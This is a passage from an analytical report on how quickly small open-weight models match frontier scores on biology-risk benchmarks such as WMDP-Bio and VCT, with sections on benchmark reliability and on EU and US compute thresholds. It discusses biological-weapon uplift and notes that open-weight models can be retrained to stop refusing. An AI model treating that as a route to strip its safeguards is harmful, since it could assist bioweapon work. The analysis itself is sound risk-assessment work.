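General benchmarks give h ≈ 3.5 months, but individual tests vary widely. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. EXAONE 4.0 32B beat that score in July, less than six months later, with about 1/21 as many parameters. The Densing Law predicts that a reduction of that size would take 15 months.

The model size needed for a given score has fallen more slowly on WMDP-Bio. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, scored about 85%. Gemma 4 31B, released 20 months later, scores 85.9% with about a thirteenth of the parameters. That is 3.7 halvings in size, so each took at most 5.5 months. The earlier comparisons of WMDP-Bio scores gave 11 and 21 months per halving, but they used models from 2025 or before, and the testers probably understated the reasoning models' scores. The new figure may be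 too low, because Meta lets models reason at length before answering.

| Evidence | Time for the required size to halve |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, R1 to EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1.3 months |
| Five general benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues | 3.3 months |
| Six general benchmarks, Puri | 3.6 months |
| WMDP-Bio, Llama 3.1 405B to Gemma 4 31B | At most 5.5 months |
| Obscure facts, Li | About three years, or never |

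Halving a model's size lowers recall by 4.5 points, and the last row is that loss divided by Li's monthly gain of 0.13 points. If the true gain is zero, the required size never falls. Benjamin and Lawrence judged about 9% of Li's questions ambiguous or wrong and rejected the study's size estimates for closed models. But they found no progress at a fixed size in any of their checks.

Li ran the same regression on four public benchmarks. At a fixed size, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, 0.6 on MMLU and 0.03 on SimpleQA. That ordering fits the earlier prediction that small models catch up last on obscure facts. In the GPQA series, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student trailed R1 by 9.4 points in January 2025. At 2.0 points a month, small models would have closed that gap in 4.7 months, but they took 5.7.

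Adding the two parts together gives too high a small-model lag when h takes its general value. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and shrinking it to 35 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or 17 months at 3.5 months each. Adding the open models' own lag of four months gives 21 months, almost twice the lag on the capabilities index. A likely reason is that the largest models use their parameters inefficiently. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time but far from the densest, because developers can rarely afford to train a very large model as thoroughly as a small one. Matching such a model with a smaller one therefore takes less time than the parameter counts suggest.

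### The biology lag, test by test

The biology tests have far fewer dated scores than GPQA Diamond. The table combines the scores from the two previous sections with release dates, mostly from Epoch AI. For unmatched scores on every test except World-Class Biology, the lag is counted up to 10 August 2026, the date of Meta's comparison of three small models.

| Test | Frontier score | First small model known to match it | Lag in months |
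|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | GPT-4, 82.2% (March 2023) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 22 to 37 |
| WMDP-Bio | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90.1% (February 2026) | None | Over 5 |
| VCT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.6% (October 2024) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | At most 17 |
| VCT | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.6% (March 2025) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | At most 12 |
| VCT | o3, 43.8% (April 2025) | Gemma 4 31B, 0.3 points short | About 11.5 |
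| VCT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46.9% (February 2026) | None | Over 5 |
| HPCT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.3% (February 2026) | None | Over 5 |
| MBCT | GPT-5.4, 51.9% (March 2026) | None | Over 5 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.9% (February 2026) | None | Over 5 |
| World-Class Biology | GPT-5.2, 56.2% (December 2025) | None, and no small model's score published | Over 6 |

On WMDP-Bio, the lag is between 22 and 37 months. The best small model tested from January 2025, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model, came out 22 months after GPT-4 and still scored below it. Gemma 4 came out 37 months after GPT-4 and scored clearly above it. The two-part formula gives 29 months, near the middle of that range. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 within 16 months, and shrinking it to Gemma 4's size takes another 13, at 3.5 months per halving in size.

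This lag is surprisingly long, since WMDP-Bio was supposed to be one of the easier tests for small models. GPT-4's score was unusually high. Three years later, the best frontier score in Meta's table is only eight points higher, so one point on this test represents several months of frontier progress. The lag is much shorter for a lower score. Yi-34B came within seven points of GPT-4 after eight months, but small models then needed at least 14 more months to close the gap.

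The VCT figures are the most useful because they cover three frontier scores on a test of practical knowledge. Meta published Gemma 4's VCT score in August 2026, but the lag should be measured to April, when anyone could first download the model.

Two of the three lags are upper limits, because nobody has published VCT scores for the small models of 2025. If Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, released in July 2025, matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the VCT, the first of these lags would be 9 months instead of 17.

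The o3 row roughly fits the two-part formula. In August 2025, less than four months after o3's release, OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b was about level with o3 on average across SecureBio's tests. Shrinking from 117 billion parameters to Gemma 4's 31 billion takes 1.9 halvings, or just under seven months at the general rate. Together, these periods give a predicted lag of a little over 10 months, and Gemma 4 came within a third of a point of o3 after 11.5. The agreement is partly luck, because OpenAI never released that version of gpt-oss-120b and its comparison with o3 used an average across tests, not VCT alone.

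On the other tests, the minimum lags mostly reflect how recently the frontier models came out. They rule out a lag as short as two or three months behind the best model on each test, but little else. Gemma 4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on MBCT only six weeks after that model's release, but this is not evidence of a six-week lag, because an older frontier model may have reached Gemma 4's score long before.

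The minimum lag for World-Class Biology is based on the large open models, which still trailed GPT-5.2 when Reflection AI tested them in or after July 2026. It seems safe to assume that no small model would have done better, though nobody has published small models' scores on this test.

A reasonable range for practical virology is therefore 9 to 17 months. The upper end is the longest of the dated VCT lags, and the lower end allows for the possibility that an untested small model reached these levels earlier. The weakest assumption is that Gemma 4, or something released within a few months of it, was the first small model to do so. A well-run test of half a dozen older small models would settle this and could shift the range by several months, almost certainly downwards.

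The range also assumes that Meta included the questions with images, as SecureBio did. It covers frontier scores only up to o3's. Small models may take longer to match later scores if the remaining questions require rarer knowledge.

### With a limit of 8, 35 or 120 billion parameters

Someone with an ordinary laptop instead of a gaming card can run a model of about 8 billion parameters, and a workstation or a single data-centre processor can run one of 120 billion. The table shows how the lag changes with the hardware. The GPQA Diamond figures are calculated from dated scores, and the VCT range is adjusted using the general halving time.

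| Frontier score to match | Up to 8 billion | Up to 35 billion | Up to 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 3 Opus (47%) | 10.8 months | 6.6 months | 6.6 months or less |
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54%) | 8.9 months | 5.3 months | 5.3 months or less |
| GPQA Diamond, o1-mini (60%) | 6.2 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months or less |
| GPQA Diamond, o1 (75%) | Over 8 months | 8 to 16 months | 8 months or less |
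| VCT, scores up to o3's | 16 to 25 months | 9 to 17 months | 4 to 11 months |

On GPQA Diamond, the tighter limit of 8 billion parameters added about four months to the lag in 2024 and two by March 2025, when LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B scored 62.6%. The first figure in that column is for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, whose score of 49.1% was measured by DeepSeek itself. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, from a family that first appeared in February 2026, has since scored 76.1%, passing o1. On a test that rewards reasoning, a model small enough for a laptop is now not far behind one that needs a gaming graphics card.

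The VCT column for 8 billion parameters is a projection, since nobody has published a VCT score for a model that small. Going from 35 to 8 billion takes 2.1 halvings, which adds about seven and a half months at the general rate. If VCT scores depend on model size more as WMDP-Bio scores do, at up to 5.5 months per halving, the addition is closer to a year. If they follow the pattern of Li's obscure facts, an 8-billion-parameter model may not reach o3's score without a search engine. WMDP-Bio scores suggest that being this small lowers a model's score considerably. By March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, the best tested model with up to 8 billion parameters still scored almost ten points below GPT-4.

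Raising the size limit to 120 billion parameters removes 1.8 halvings, or about six months, from the lag. That range starts at four months because models with a size limit cannot, on average, catch up sooner than open models without one. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b matched o3 in under four months, which is at the low end of the range. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's tests. It beat o1 after eight months and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 79%, after just over five.

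gpt-oss-120b compares less well with earlier frontier models on Epoch AI's broader capabilities index. It scores 140.8, which is above o1-mini but below o1, a frontier model released almost eight months earlier.

A higher limit helps only if someone has recently released a good model of that size. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* ranks open models that fit on an expensive laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. In its ranking, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that takes up 14 gigabytes scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, while GLM-4.5-Air, an older model that takes up 57 gigabytes, scores 23. A year of progress in training can therefore improve scores more than a fourfold increase in memory does.

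## Do the scores overstate what small models can do?

Scores on public tests probably overstate what small models can do, by the equivalent of a few months of progress. SecureBio's private tests are harder to game, so when a small model matches an earlier frontier score on them, the result deserves more trust. Some scores may also be too low, for reasons that affect small and frontier models differently.

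### Tuning to public tests

A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training it on the questions, or on many similar ones, without making it much more capable. Epoch AI thinks small open models are more likely than others to be optimised for particular benchmarks. It therefore warns that their "real-world" lag may be somewhat longer than the 6 to 12 months it measured.

Private tests offer a check on public scores. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put the best open models 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on nine public tests, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The researchers set thresholds on each test, usually five points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025,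 a gap of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such measurements. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, much like the small-model lag on GPQA Diamond.

The comparison covers open models of any size, and secrecy may not explain the whole difference:

- None of the private tests is about biology. They cover mathematics, coding, puzzles and long texts, and open models may simply be weaker at those.
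- To keep their questions secret, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.
- OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised closed models' scores.
- Few tests include every model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which measurements to discard for that reason, and the researchers overruled some of them.

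A small open model can match an earlier frontier model on one test and fall far behind it on another. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b slightly outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. But on SimpleBench, a private test of common-sense reasoning, Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-120b at 22%, less than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and slightly below the 24% scored by Claude 3 Opus, which was released 17 months before gpt-oss-120b.

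The biology scores allow a similar check on small models, because GPQA Diamond is public and VCT is private. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6-27B all have GPQA scores that frontier models first reached between March and July 2025. On VCT, Gemma 4 is level with o3 and Muse Glimmer with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from spring 2025, so the public and private results for these two models are within about three months of each other. But Qwen3.6's VCT score matches a frontier model from October 2024, which puts it five to nine months further behind on the private test than on the public one. Tuning could explain that gap, but so could a lack of stored facts about virology.

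Making test questions public may also distort scores less than people assume. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found that tests curated by experts stayed useful for longer, but tests with private data did not. This is some evidence that leaked questions are not the main reason scores rise. It does not rule out training on similar questions, which developers can do even for a private test once they know its format.

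### When testers disagree

DeepSeek reported 59.1% on GPQA Diamond for its 14-billion-parameter distilled model. Epoch AI lists 48% in its comparison table and 45% on its page for the model, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B*. The test has only one set of 198 questions and DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each, so the gap of 11 to 14 points must come from different testing procedures rather than chance.

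Suppose this model were the only small one available. The lag would then depend heavily on whose score one used:

| Source of the score | Score | First frontier model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.1% | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI's comparison table | 48% | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.3 |
| Epoch AI's own test | 45% | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 10.8 |

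The choice of tester makes more difference here than a year of other research on the lag has made. The main GPQA series does not rely on this model. The four-month lag behind o1-mini comes from the 32-billion-parameter student, whose scores all fall between 62% and 64.3%. If that model were also excluded, the next small model to pass o1-mini in Epoch AI's table would be s1.1-32B, from Stanford and several partners, which scored 63.6% in February 2025. The lag would then rise from 4.3 months to five.

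Do developers exaggerate in general? Epoch AI compared the scores reported for eight developers' best models with its own results, using this statistic:

z = (reported score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

A value beyond about ±2 would suggest a real difference, but none of the eight went beyond ±1. The reported scores were on average only 0.7 points higher than the measured ones, which is about ten days of progress at two points a month, the rate at which GPQA scores rise for a fixed model size. For R1, the two scores differ by 0.2 points.

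This is good evidence that developers report their flagship models' scores honestly, but the comparison included no small distilled models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model scored 56% in Epoch AI's tests, nine points below the score DeepSeek reported. If the standard error were the same as Epoch AI found for R1, the z-score for the gap would be about 2.9 for that model and 4.4 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

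Mistral's Magistral Small has a similar gap between its scores, with 64% in Epoch AI's small-model table and 48% in Epoch AI's own test of version 1.1. Scores for small models without reasoning training vary less. The two figures for each of Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 differ by no more than two points, though Gemma 3 27B scored six points higher in Epoch AI's own test than in the table.

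Small reasoning models therefore seem unusually sensitive to how they are tested. A model that writes thousands of words before answering has many chances to run out of room or to give its answer in a form the grading program cannot read. If this explains the gap, DeepSeek's higher figure may better reflect what its student model can do when set up well, while the lower figure may reflect what a careless user would get.

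### WMDP-Bio questions that give away the answer

O'Brien and colleagues found that picking the longest option on every WMDP-Bio question scores 46%. After the correction for guessing used earlier, that is equivalent to knowing 28% of the answers.

The researchers then showed three language models the answer options without the questions. All three models still chose the correct answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, almost a third. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The researchers discarded the 405 questions, which left 868.

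They also built a second version, with 1,076 questions, that never shows a model the options side by side. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts it for length, and takes the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. They left out questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options.

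A failed experiment gives another hint of how much test-taking skill affects scores. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models false biology by training them on scientific texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain errors. The models' scores often went up, even though false texts should not teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more attuned to biology and therefore better at exploiting clues in the questions.

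These shortcuts inflate every model's score, so they do not necessarily change which model is ahead. Assume that both GPT-4 and Gemma 4 31B get all 405 of the easy questions right. Their scores on the other 868 would be:

score on the rest = (s − 0.318) / 0.682

Here s is the score on the full test. GPT-4's score falls from 82.2% to 74%, and Gemma 4's falls from 85.9% to 79%. The published scores overstate both models' knowledge, but Gemma 4 still leads, by about 5 points instead of 3.7.

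The comparison would be unfair if one model were better at spotting clues than the other. Meta let Gemma 4 reason at length before it answered, whereas GPT-4 had no reasoning training. Gemma 4 leads by 47 questions, and it might have gained that many by comparing the answer options, without knowing more biology. If so, small models have taken longer to match GPT-4's knowledge than the 22 to 37 months estimated from the scores. Testing both models on the 868 questions would show whether this happened.

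VCT's all-or-nothing format leaves less room for such tricks.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the top three scores as 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, a spread of two questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that nearly half of its 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often.

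Several biology tests show signs of saturation. Justen (2025) ran 27 frontier models ten times each on eight tests in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. The study found signs of saturation in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of MMLU, and PubMedQA (a test based on abstracts of medical papers). In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that WMDP and LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA) were largely saturated but VCT was not.

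Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains why saturated tests are misleading. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common version is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

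If a is 1, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 succeed 95% and 98% of the time on an easy question with a difficulty of 0, and 38% and 62% of the time on a question with a difficulty of 3.5. A test full of easy questions would therefore make the models look almost equal, despite their difference in ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

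A few well-chosen questions can therefore replace a long test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the method to tests of whether models behave safely. For several of those tests, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score when they were picked one at a time to suit the model.

A study by the American research organisation RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the biology tasks no longer provide useful information about models. A group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent progress has been concentrated on those tasks. In theory, they are also the most relevant to real-world risks.

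A small model could match a frontier model's total on the easy questions while trailing it on the hard ones. Meta's results fit that pattern. Muse Glimmer is only two points behind GPT-5.4 on WMDP-Bio, but more than 12 behind on VCT. Judged by WMDP-Bio alone, a model for a gaming graphics card would seem to have almost caught up with a leading closed model of the same year.

VCT scores still have room to rise, since GPT-5.5 scored only 52% in April 2026. The VCT lags are therefore much less exposed to this problem than the lags based on WMDP-Bio or recent GPQA scores.

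### From a model's score to a person's

A model may answer test questions well and still be of little use to somebody who doesn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had access to AI models and the internet, and others only to the internet. They worked on questions and computer tasks from eight sets, including VCT, HPCT and World-Class Biology, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest.

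Access to AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no help from AI or colleagues.

The novices using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On MBCT they scored 25.3%, about half the best model's 49.2%. But they matched the models' average of about 41% on HPCT, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard general questions, they scored 27.8%, higher than any model. So on some tests, but not all, a high model score overstates how much the model helps a novice.

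The participants mainly used o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, later, Claude Opus 4. All are closed models, and the novices could compare one model's answer with another's. But Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer have since roughly matched the VCT scores of two of these models. If the small models are as helpful in conversation as their scores suggest, a novice with a gaming graphics card could now get similar help on VCT questions. That is far from certain, because small models know fewer obscure facts and a novice would struggle to notice when a model makes one up.

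The written part of the study also had only ten participants, who each answered some questions with AI and others without it. Everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. The whole study took place at a computer.

#### What happens at the bench

People who doubt that AI adds much to the risk of biological weapons usually point to physical obstacles. Ho and Berg discuss two: the manual skill that comes only from doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think the skill argument is somewhat overstated, because virologists do not rank skill clearly above other obstacles, but they agree that existing tests barely cover either obstacle. Overall, they think the tests make it plausible that AI could help an amateur build a weapon, but are not strong evidence that it can.

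There is some evidence that AI-written answers work outside a test. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that researchers tested AI-written protocols in real laboratories and confirmed that they worked. But ordinary laboratory work is messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier tests, built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers, can miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations.

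These doubts apply to frontier models as much as to small ones. They are good reasons to be careful about what 43% on VCT means for the danger, but they would change the lag only if performance fell more for small models than for large ones between the test and laboratory work. That seems likely, since messy problems tend to need broad knowledge, but no experiment has measured the difference.

### Why some scores are too low

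The same tests can also underestimate models, most obviously when testers count refusals as errors:

recorded score = accuracy on answered questions × (1 − share refused)

Suppose a frontier model refuses 35% of the questions on a test and gets 60% of the rest right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 39%, and a small model that answers every question could match it with much less knowledge. Refusals can therefore make the lag look much too short. They are also weak evidence of what a user can get from the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

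If a small open-weight model refuses to answer test questions, its score may understate what a modified copy would do, because the developer cannot stop anyone from retraining the model to answer.

Formatting failures mostly hurt weaker models. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured averages of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for one of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter models, well below the 25% expected from guessing. These models probably scored so low because they often failed to give an answer in the required form. Yi-34B scored 75.3% on WMDP-Bio, where it did not have to write out an answer, so it could handle questions with four options.

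The lack of search tools probably matters most. Most of the scores compared here come from models working from memory, where small models are weakest. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. Even the models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. A small model with a good search engine could therefore make up for much of the knowledge it lacks, and would probably gain more from searching than a large model that already knows the facts.

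Better scores with search would not mean an equal increase in danger. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can also use that tool directly, so the model adds less. Its contribution is finding the right paper quickly and explaining it, which a small model may do well enough.

### Which way is the lag biased?

The measured lag is probably too short for models working from memory. The bias is largest on public tests. If the four-month difference between public and private tests also holds for small models, Epoch AI's average lag of 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond would become about 11 months. This correction is rough because the four-month difference comes from larger models and other subjects. The results for Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer also suggest that some small models need little or no correction.

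The estimate of 9 to 17 months for VCT needs less adjustment, because the test is private and far from saturated. The true lag could be longer if refusals lowered the frontier models' scores, or shorter if older small models that weren't tested would have matched those scores. Without better data, there is no good reason to move the range either way.

Access to search could reverse the bias, so that the scores understate what small models can do. A small model with search might match an older frontier model working from memory much sooner than 9 months after the frontier model's release. It is fairer to compare the models with the same tools. The lag would probably still be shorter than when both work from memory, because the large model has less to gain from search.

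## What do compute thresholds see of these models?

The small models whose developers have published enough figures to estimate training compute all fall below every compute threshold that triggers safety duties. Several far larger open-weight models also fall below them, including R1, which DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, New York and Illinois. Qwen3-32B, which has the highest training compute of the small models in the table below, used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

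### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider has these duties even if it publishes the weights or is based outside the EU.

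The European Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

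The 10²⁵ figure comes from the original Act, which the EU amended in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the amendment addresses problems such as missing technical standards and postpones the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act. The Commission can also change the figure without a new law, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

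The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a language model counts as general-purpose. Every model in the table below exceeds that figure. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model is open-source, but neither duty concerns biological risk.

### The American states' threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words. The Illinois law takes effect in stages (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

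| Law | Threshold | Does revenue matter? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | No | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, more duties above $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, more duties above $500 million a year | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, more duties above $500 million a year | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

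In all three states, a company that trains a frontier model must publish a short report on it and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents, whatever the company's revenue. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. In California and New York, the main civil penalties apply only to these larger companies.

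The state laws target the danger that the biology tests are meant to approximate. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The laws exclude information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. That exclusion probably covers much of the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, but it is less likely to cover the unwritten bench experience behind VCT.

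President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Where the models fall

For most models, the formula C = 6ND gives the training compute directly from figures the developers have published. OpenAI has not published token counts for its gpt-oss models, but its model card reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors. The Commission's guidelines include a formula for such cases:

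C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L is their running time in seconds, H is their peak speed, and U is the share of that speed they achieved. In the Commission's example, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that. On those figures, training gpt-oss-120b took (2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That estimate is probably too high. With 5.1 billion active parameters, gpt-oss-120b would have needed to process about 120 trillion tokens to use that much compute in ordinary training. More likely, the processors ran well below half speed or spent much of the time on reinforcement learning. Even at full speed, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU threshold.

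| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | – | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 37% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 4% |
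| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 7% | 0.7% |
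| Yi-34B | 34 billion | 3 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | – | About 4 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |

Only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold, and no model in the table reaches the states' threshold. **The EU threshold excludes some large open-weight models as well as small ones.** Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs a rack of data-centre hardware, but its training used less than half as much compute as that of Qwen3-32B, which fits on a gaming card. The main reason is Kimi K2's mixture-of-experts design.

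Llama 3.1 405B is also no longer especially capable, since Gemma 4 31B matches it on WMDP-Bio. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it too would exceed the EU threshold. Yet Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6-27B have all passed its WMDP-Bio score.

Gemma 4 31B would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if it were trained on about 54 trillion tokens, Muse Glimmer on 56 trillion and Qwen3.6-27B on 62 trillion. Google trained Gemma 3 27B, the previous generation, on 14 trillion tokens, so Gemma 4 31B is probably below the threshold unless Google nearly quadrupled that amount.

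Dense small models are getting closer to the compute thresholds. Qwen3-32B used about 12 times as much compute as Yi-34B, a model of similar size released 17 months earlier. A dense model with 35 billion parameters would cross the EU threshold if trained on 48 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 45 trillion that Thinking Machines Lab used for Inkling. The states' threshold is out of reach for that model, which would need 480 trillion tokens. The EU threshold is also out of reach for a sparse model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would need about 500 trillion.

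### The teacher's compute

R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about a third of the EU threshold, and reinforcement learning added little. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its training (10,400 × 32 × 16). Suppose that they averaged 10,000 tokens. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six more, so the total is:

8 × (37 × 10⁹) × (5.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

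This is about 0.5% of V3's pretraining compute. R1 went through further rounds of training, but even if they used ten times this amount, R1's total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a rule added all of the teacher's training compute to the student's, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would still be below the EU threshold, at about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What distillation adds

Three passes through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of training examples, which average 5,355 tokens each, come to 12.9 billion tokens. For the student built on Qwen2.5-32B, the formula gives:

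6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 0.07% of the compute that went into Qwen2.5-32B.

Generating the examples also took compute. Writing 4.3 billion tokens with R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek discarded some of the answers. If it generated ten for every one it kept, generation took 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and distillation took 5.7 × 10²¹ in total, or 0.16% of the base model's compute. The total would reach 1% only if DeepSeek had generated about 100 answers for each one it kept.

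Other projects have used far less compute. Stanford's s1 is a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on just 1,000 worked examples. It was the forerunner of s1.1-32B, which outscored o1-mini on GPQA Diamond. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. By the Commission's formula, this is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.001% of the base model's compute.

Llama 3.1 8B appears to have gained 23 points on GPQA Diamond through distillation that took less than 0.1% as much compute as Meta had used to pretrain it. A threshold based on total compute cannot distinguish the model before distillation from the model after it.

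### How the rules count it

The EU rules count considerably more kinds of compute than the state laws do.

| Compute used for | EU, when testing for 10²⁵ | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
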